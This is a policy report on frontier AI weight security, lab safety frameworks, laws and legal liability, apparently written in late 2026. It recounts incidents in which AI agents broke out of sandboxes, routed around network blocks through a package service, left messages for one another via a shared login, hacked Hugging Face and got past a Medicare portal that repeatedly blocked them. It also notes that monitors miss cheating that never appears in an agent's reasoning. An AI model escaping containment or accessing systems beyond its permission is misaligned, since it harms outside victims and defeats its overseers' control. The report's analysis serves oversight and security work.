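Most of SL3 depends more on organisation than on new technology. A company can store copies of its weights in fewer places, give fewer people access, require two approvals and hire outside hackers to test its defences. RAND considered most of its urgent recommendations feasible within about a year. Vetting staff and building a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of the workforce if that is more, may take somewhat longer.

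SL4 can require a company to rearrange its data centres and buy specialised hardware, and RAND doubted that standard cloud services could meet it. SL4 also calls for about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hackers. A company cannot hire such people quickly if its rivals want them too.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. SecurityWeek reports an estimate that the hardest measures, such as special hardware and isolated networks, could take five years, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. RAND normally advises finishing one level before spending heavily on the next, but says a company in a hurry may have to start early on the slow measures of the higher levels.

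*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. IFP, the think tank that published it, warns that the country would still be years away from such protection if its security depended on it tomorrow. Nevo also led RAND's work on the levels, so his support for SL5 is not an independent check on them. Some of the experts RAND consulted believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

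There is little public evidence of which security level any developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, guesses that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but stresses that no company has published this. RAND writes in its 2026 work on methods that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

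If the guess is roughly right, developers have defences against individual criminals and partial defences against gangs and insiders, but not against a state. Partial progress may protect developers less than it seems to. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, excellent encryption would not protect the weights if an employee with permission to copy them were a spy.

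### Keeping a company's own agents in

Defences that stop thieves from stealing a model's weights can also stop an AI agent from escaping. SL4 includes a test in which a program inside the protected setup, much like an escaping agent, keeps trying to copy itself and connect to the internet. But a company also runs agents in places where it keeps no weights, and the danger in July came from one of those places.

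OpenAI's defences were not independent enough, because the same shared package service offered a way past several of them. On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their sandboxes and took control of the virtual machines that contained them. One then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent got around the block through the package service.

Shared credentials made this worse. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package service, so they could leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. In June, the agents also used that login as the first step towards gaining administrator rights. If every run has its own short-lived login with few permissions, one agent's discovery is less useful to the others, and staff can see which agent did what.

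When monitoring finds a problem, someone has to decide whether to stop the run. In June a tool raised the alarm and staff found the cause, but the test continued for another week. A company needs someone on duty with the authority to stop a run and a quick way to do it. Its rules should favour stopping when the facts are unclear, because a late stop can harm another company, while a needless one wastes some computing time.

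OpenAI says it has made or begun these changes:

- It is restricting outgoing connections to an approved list. Risky runs may no longer reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages.
- Risky code has to run inside virtual machines, with one network barrier around the sandbox and a separate one around the wider cluster.
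- AI monitors read agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and the aim is to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
- Staff should pause a run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- It is developing tools to stop whole groups of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.
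- It is using its own models to attack its research systems regularly and find weaknesses first.

The pause rule addresses the June failure directly, because responders knew then that the alarm was real and the rule would have required them to pause the test. An hour from alert to pause is much shorter than the 13 hours in which agents took over several of Hugging Face's clusters. But it would be barely short enough to interrupt the theft of a 4-bit model at 1 gigabit per second, which is another reason to cap outgoing data.

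Some of these measures were still plans when OpenAI published them in August, and outsiders have not confirmed how well they work. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, so monitors that rely on reading that reasoning will miss some cases. Network records that the agent cannot alter offer a separate check. In its products, OpenAI can also have a second model review risky actions before they happen. Preliminary tests suggest that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it examined.

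Anthropic's search of its own test records shows the risk of leaving such work to AI alone, because the AI agent it first relied on missed a case. Even the much wider search that followed could find an attack only after it had happened. Anthropic could have caught its mistake earlier by checking before each run whether the test environment was connected to the internet.

### When the defenders' models refuse

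To understand the July attack quickly, Hugging Face staff first sent attack commands and malicious code to leading commercial models, but safety filters rejected the requests. Hugging Face says the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The model helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, reconstructing the timeline and separating real damage from decoys.

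*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the blocked model was American and that the episode caused a political argument. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". A month earlier, the Trump administration had blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could get around one model's filters on hacking. American developers were therefore under pressure both to loosen their filters and to strengthen them.

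Sacks is right that a filter achieves little if attackers can download an equally capable model. But his argument does not apply to abilities that only the leading closed models have, and AISI found that open-weight models were several months behind on hacking tasks. Hugging Face advised companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, and did not ask developers to drop their safeguards.

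Trusted-access schemes are a possible compromise. The developer checks who a customer is and what work they do, then gives approved defenders a model with fewer restrictions. The version of Claude that Hacktron used came from such a scheme. Defenders get the strongest models this way, and the developer can still watch for misuse.

Such a scheme works best for defenders who join before an attack. A small company that hasn't joined could lose days applying while intruders are in its network. Attackers also have reason to steal approved accounts, and the accounts' owners may misuse them. GTG-1002's hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms, so a developer has to check such claims outside the conversation.

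Privacy is a harder problem, because a victim that uses a hosted model has to send another company its records of the attack, which contain stolen passwords and details of its network. In July the attacker's models belonged to OpenAI, although neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew it yet. If Hugging Face had used an approved OpenAI account, it would have sent its evidence to the company responsible. It avoided this by running GLM-5.2 locally.

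Forlini quotes Clément Delangue saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but the July attack supports his claim. Defenders would benefit from having both trusted access, to find flaws in quiet times, and a local model for emergencies. The local model does not have to be Chinese, though Hugging Face found a Chinese one the most practical in July.

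### Speed and security

The higher security levels slow research down. At SL4, the security team can veto decisions about products and working methods, even commercially important ones. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair a fault, even if the service is down.

Security measures that slow development put a developer at a disadvantage in a close race. If they make a year's work take 10% longer, the developer finishes about five weeks late. The lead among models changes about every seven weeks, so this delay could take away much of the developer's time in the lead. Its customers might leave for a faster rival, which might be less careful.

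Supporters of strict security reply that a lead is worth nothing if someone steals it. The argument is most convincing for training methods, which a thief can use in one model after another. It is less convincing for weights, because a company whose weights are stolen still has its customers, its chips and the staff who can build the next model. A rival state would gain a great deal, but the company's sales might change little.

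That difference explains why companies are likely to spend too little on security. Delays hurt them immediately, while a theft may never happen or may never be discovered, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer could reduce these delays by applying the strictest rules only where they matter most. For example, a model kept for internal research serves no customers, so it could stay on an isolated network.

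Rules that bind all competitors would also help, because no company would fall behind by obeying them, though foreign rivals might not face the same rules. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments share the cost of measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Their experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important priorities in AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and, as they disclose, could profit from several of the recommendations. Public money would make most sense for the module, since every developer could use it and none has much reason to pay for it alone.

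## What security do AI companies owe, by promise and by law?

AI companies make most of their security promises in voluntary documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage the most serious dangers from their models. Since 2025, laws in Europe and a few American states have begun to require such documents and add other duties. These promises and laws differ most in which attackers they cover, which matters because protection that stops criminals may do little against an intelligence agency.

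### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy originally required Anthropic to adopt a stricter set of safeguards if a model became dangerous enough. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, is the strictest it has defined in detail.

Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model met Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard if it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. The standard covered activists, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It also covered state programmes that try common methods on many targets at once, but not those that devise a new chain of attacks for one victim.

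Within those limits, ASL-3 is demanding. Anthropic (2026) lists measures from its 2024 plans that include making access to model weights temporary and subject to a colleague's approval, creating decoy files that look like them, and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also changed the standard so that it no longer required protection against most spies among the company's own staff. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees who work for a government or act under its pressure. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

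Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. Its main worry at this level was that models might help people make chemical or biological weapons. That danger would grow most if many people had a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards on the public version than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the model's weights. This argument is reasonable for weapons but poor for espionage, because a state needs only one copy of the weights and one employee willing to steal it.

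Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company might be unable to meet stricter levels alone, and cites RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". It also argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks all developers should do.

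| What models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
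| Automate the work of top research teams, including in AI | Research into extreme security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

By recommending SL4, Anthropic accepts that developers of such models should be able to resist most ordinary state operations, but it writes that it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations unilaterally. It does make some conditional promises, including one to delay its work if it clearly leads all its competitors in building a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risks are contained, though it may end the delay sooner if it loses the lead.

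Anthropic's security improvements may also come too late. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) writes that its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The target date for its main goal of hardening its systems against theft and sabotage is 1 July 2027, and it aims to complete only "a strong majority" of the planned improvements. The models for which it recommends SL4 could therefore arrive months before it finishes this work. Even then, its security may not reach SL4, and Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

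Anthropic has started to explore stronger protection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, one of RAND's SL5 measures, would be feasible within one to two years. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), by October it had built a prototype to test how much extreme security would slow its work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon but had postponed the accompanying physical security. It had also built a tool that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an intruder had altered the model.

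### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls, including layered defences, restricted access and audits, for any model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level. OpenAI does not place these controls on RAND's scale, so it is hard to tell what class of attacker they should stop. For a model at the "Critical" level, that version requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI has since classified Astra as Critical and released it, so presumably the company either considers this condition met or has changed it.

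Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends security "generally aligned" with SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. At SL2, a criminal gang might be able to steal a model that is very good at hacking, and a state almost certainly could.

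Google DeepMind and Anthropic both tie SL4 to the automation of AI research. They seem to expect states to try hardest to steal a model that can build better models. But states may try sooner, since a model that finds software flaws is already useful to a spy agency.

### Can outsiders hold the companies to their word?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54%. The scores measure what the companies had written by late 2025, which may differ from what they did, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite.

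The reviewers also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. With such wording, outsiders cannot show that a company has broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi similarly objects that, under the new policy, Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as a good argument.

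He is largely right, because Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the final say on most decisions. But Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures. An outside expert must also review any risk report that covers a model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The yearly review covers only procedure, though, so Anthropic could pass it with weak security.

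### What the laws require

| Law | Takes effect | Main security duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights, and follow the plan | The state's attorney general |
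| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers security | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | Outside auditors, from 2028 |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 101 lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

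The Act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. They must also send their safety frameworks to the AI Office.

California's law relies more on public disclosure. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from copying or changing unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including violations of the company's own framework. That maximum is about half a percent of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra. SaferAI's reviewers note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

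Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. It is easier to show that a company broke a commitment to delay software changes by 24 hours than a commitment to use "appropriate" controls. Anthropic covers its obligations under such laws in a separate compliance document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break California's law.

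The final version of New York's act resembles California's but is stricter in places. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois law goes further than California's in protecting model weights from theft. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that the Illinois act, signed by the governor on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to adopt safeguards for the weights. California mainly requires developers to publish a plan and follow it, even if the plan is weak.

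### Does any law require protection against states?

None of these laws specifies which class of attacker a company must be able to stop. The European code comes closest, because a company that expects states to attack must include them in its security goal. Frontier developers could hardly say they did not expect such an attack. Anthropic's stock-market filing, for example, warns of pressure on its staff from state-backed groups. The Commission could argue that protection is not "adequate" if it ignores an attacker the company has publicly named, but the company could reply that no developer can yet stop the strongest states.

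That reply is partly persuasive, because a law that required SL5 today would in effect ban frontier AI. But a law could require SL3 now and SL4 by a fixed date, which would give companies time to hire staff and rebuild their data centres. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, already recommends SL4 for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, and lawmakers could adopt that standard.

### Does any law cover a developer's own agents?

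The rules deal even less well with harm that a developer's agents do to others during testing. Company frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic's section on misaligned AI, for example, covers sabotage that makes a later global disaster substantially more likely. A break-in at one company, such as the one at Hugging Face, would normally be too small to count.

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so the Act may not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already on the market.

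The European code is more useful here because it asks signatories to isolate models in sandboxes and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. That deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI's delay was in noticing the attack rather than in reporting it. The Commission also could not have issued a fine then, because its power to fine began in August.

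California law requires a developer's framework to cover dangers from internal use of its models, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. But loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. It can also be an incident when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it under this law. Ordinary laws on hacking and negligence may still apply to such an attack.

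This is a serious gap, because the accidents of 2026 were this kind of event. A simple remedy would be to require developers to tell the authorities, and ideally the victims, whenever their agents access an outside system without authorisation, whatever the damage. Google would then have had to report its three cases in July.

### Federal action in the United States

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. According to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), the director of the NSA controls which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then agree to work with the government on those models. The order rules out mandatory licences and directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting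 people who use AI to break into computers.

Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), some critics fear that the scheme is a first step towards stricter regulation, while others think a voluntary scheme is too weak for the threat.

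The administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that it was still unclear which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework requires developers to secure their weights.

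In June, the administration blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models, which suggests why a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the government. The administration reportedly acted through a letter that required an export licence for the models, but this is unconfirmed. Whatever the legal basis, the government showed that it could take a model off the market, but that power does not oblige a developer to protect the model from theft.

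On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Congress may pass something stronger. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand incident reporting, add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and override state AI laws only where they are weaker.

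Anthropic has written a bill of its own and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the main terms:

- The largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.
- Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.
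- The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
- That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

In its Advanced AI Framework, which the bill is based on, Anthropic (2026) counts any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This definition is better than California's, because a state that steals a model may use it quietly for years without visibly hurting anyone. The bill is less helpful for an attack like the one in July. OpenAI might have had to report it, but the damage was far below the threshold for halting a model. Anthropic also has an interest in the bill, which would override some state laws and bar other federal agencies from suspending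 its models.

### Should Washington secure the laboratories?

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that securing frontier developers is a national security responsibility that Washington should not leave to private businesses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* bases a related argument on rivalry with China, citing estimates that Chinese developers were only seven to ten months behind, a gap that theft could close.

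The best argument for government help is that companies cannot get some of what they need on their own. Intelligence agencies know which foreign groups are attacking and how, and they can check job applicants against records that employers cannot see. A government can also threaten to retaliate against a state that steals a model.

Critics raise several objections, including cost, which depends on how much the government takes on. If the roughly 100 security staff needed for SL4 each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $30 million a year, which a leading developer could easily pay itself.

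Small developers would find the same $30 million much harder to afford. Requiring SL4 of everyone could leave the market to a few large firms, and government protection for only the leaders would subsidize them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that new AI rules should not put careful laboratories at a disadvantage or be easy to misuse by concentrating power in a few companies. The proposal was written for automated AI research, but it suits security too. A government could follow it by tying security requirements to what a model can do, so that a small company with a less dangerous model would face lighter requirements.

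Secrecy is harder to avoid, because a published list of defences would help attackers, but secrecy also hides failures. Anthropic faced a small version of this problem in July, when it stopped sharing its complete risk reports with all regular staff and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer people can now object if a report is wrong, and even fewer could in a classified government programme.

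The most serious objection concerns state control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and expects governments to take more control of frontier AI, but he warns that without checks, this could put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". The 18-day shutdown in June makes his worry concrete. A government that guards a company's data centres and vets its staff would have even more ways to pressure it, and could also demand private access to its models.

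The case for government help is therefore stronger than the case for government control. An agency could share warnings, run background checks and test a company's defences by attacking them, while the company kept running its own systems. Congress could set the required level of protection publicly and keep only the details secret.

None of this would have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents. An agency that guards laboratories against foreign spies could easily overlook what their own models do to others. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) deals with this better by proposing a public scale of hazards, including loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner at OpenAI in June could have challenged the decision to let the hacking test continue,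 but would also have needed the power to stop the test.

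## Who answers for an attack that an AI system carries out?

Security rules cover what a company has to do before an attack. After an attack, the victim has to find out who ran the attacking agent, and a court or government has to decide whether that operator is responsible for what the agent did.

### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but could not name a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only after someone had notified the FBI.

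Three matching clues connected the two companies' investigations on 20 July. While investigating the alarm about its systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the outside account where its agents had stored stolen material. It warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's evidence also showed the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package service.

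The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because some Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the open internet, where other hackers could have found them. The storage account and the hostname made a coincidence much less likely.

These matches were especially useful because the companies' first public statements seemed to describe different attacks. The Record points out that OpenAI blamed stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report shows that the agents used all three.

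### If the operator had stayed silent

Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help. It already had the hostname and the storage account, and its chief executive suspected a frontier developer. The agents had used a Modal customer's server as a base, so American investigators could also have ordered Modal to hand over any records of who had connected to that server.

A quieter attack would have been much easier to hide. In the Australian Medicare breach, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it.

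A foreign operator would have been harder to investigate. The FBI cannot force a company abroad to hand over its records, so it would have to ask that country's authorities for them. Such requests can take months, and a government that had ordered the attack would have no reason to help. Intelligence agencies might still identify the attacker, but they often keep their evidence secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check an accusation.

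AI agents make attribution harder because knowing which model carried out an attack does not reveal who was using it. Thousands of people can run the same open-weight model. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Axios to expect these attack abilities in the hands of a "lone operator renting compute by the hour". Investigators often link attacks to a group by its habits, such as its favourite tools or working hours. These habits may be less useful as evidence when agents can work around the clock and write new code for each victim.

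However, the operator of an AI system can have a far better record of an attack than a criminal gang has of its own. OpenAI kept its agents' commands and much of their reasoning. According to Information Age, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of such data for other incidents, using about 7,000 graphics chips. It had notified over 100 organisations by early October. These records help a victim only if the operator shares them or a court can demand them, and an operator with something to hide could delete them.

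### Criminal law in the United States

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew during the attack that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

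Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A prosecution is difficult because the attacker was an AI agent. An American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits for its benefit, because the employee's intent counts as the company's. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law recognises no intent on the agent's part that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

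Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks that only the first company to have such an accident could claim ignorance. Later companies' knowledge of the risk would be strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of a crime under the CFAA, because knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer.

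Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests using the CFAA's provision on reckless damage, because OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards while leaving them an indirect connection to the internet. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that prosecutors had filed no charges by 13 October. Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to people and companies that operate AI agents. Bailey doubts this would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

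Existing law handles deliberate attacks better, because a person who tells an agent to break into a rival's systems intends the break-in, just as if they had used any other hacking tool.

### Civil claims and official inquiries

Victims can sue under the CFAA, but they must show that the defendant violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. The Act also bars civil claims under it for negligently designed software, and OpenAI might argue that this bar covers a badly trained model.

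An ordinary negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The evidence of carelessness is strong, since OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm in June. Recovering damages is harder. Hugging Face lost staff time and some confidential data, but nobody was hurt, and courts in many American states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses.

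*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley would go further and make AI developers pay for harm under the same product liability rules as other manufacturers. Under the strict form of these rules, a victim need not prove carelessness. But product liability rules normally apply to products that a company sells, and OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. Strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, would fit better, but a court would first have to accept that testing an AI model's hacking skills is unusually dangerous.

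The most important case so far comes from California. A public interest law group sued OpenAI there on 29 September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

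Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit would together owe $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its search for incidents. Other ways of counting violations could produce a much larger sum. The orders Bonta wants may matter more than the penalties. He has asked the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

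According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Other developers have had similar accidents, but that does not rebut the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without proving that anyone meant to hack. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

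Hawley is leading a separate investigation in the Senate. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he sent OpenAI 16 questions, due by 1 October, and called it reckless to have continued testing after staff detected the behaviour. His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September that ended without agreement on what to do next. Democrats take over the Senate in January (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*), so Hawley will probably lose the chairmanship and with it control of the inquiry.

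### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on health. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which then found another way in.

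The agent discovered that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access.

OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, but waited another month to tell the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

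| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates the incident "low" in impact and takes the portal offline |
| 18 September | Its security chief plans to ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement |
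| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The Australian government was slow too, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. The portal stayed online with the flaw for nearly three months after the breach, including four weeks in which OpenAI knew about the flaw and Services Australia did not. Another attacker could have exploited the flaw in that time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later in September and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised for OpenAI. He said the company had wanted to establish more facts before contacting anyone, and now knew it should report even partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to attend.

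OpenAI is unlikely to face punishment in Australia. The most relevant crime is unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires prosecutors to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge, according to Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has tested that claim. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

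The government has concentrated on future cases. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It will require AI companies to report such incidents, and it will create a regulator that can impose large penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

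Australia is also considering a crime of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. Prosecutors would have to show that the company took too little care, rather than that somebody intended the attack. Companies that report an incident quickly would get some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because the government knew about the breach only because OpenAI reported it.

### When a state is responsible

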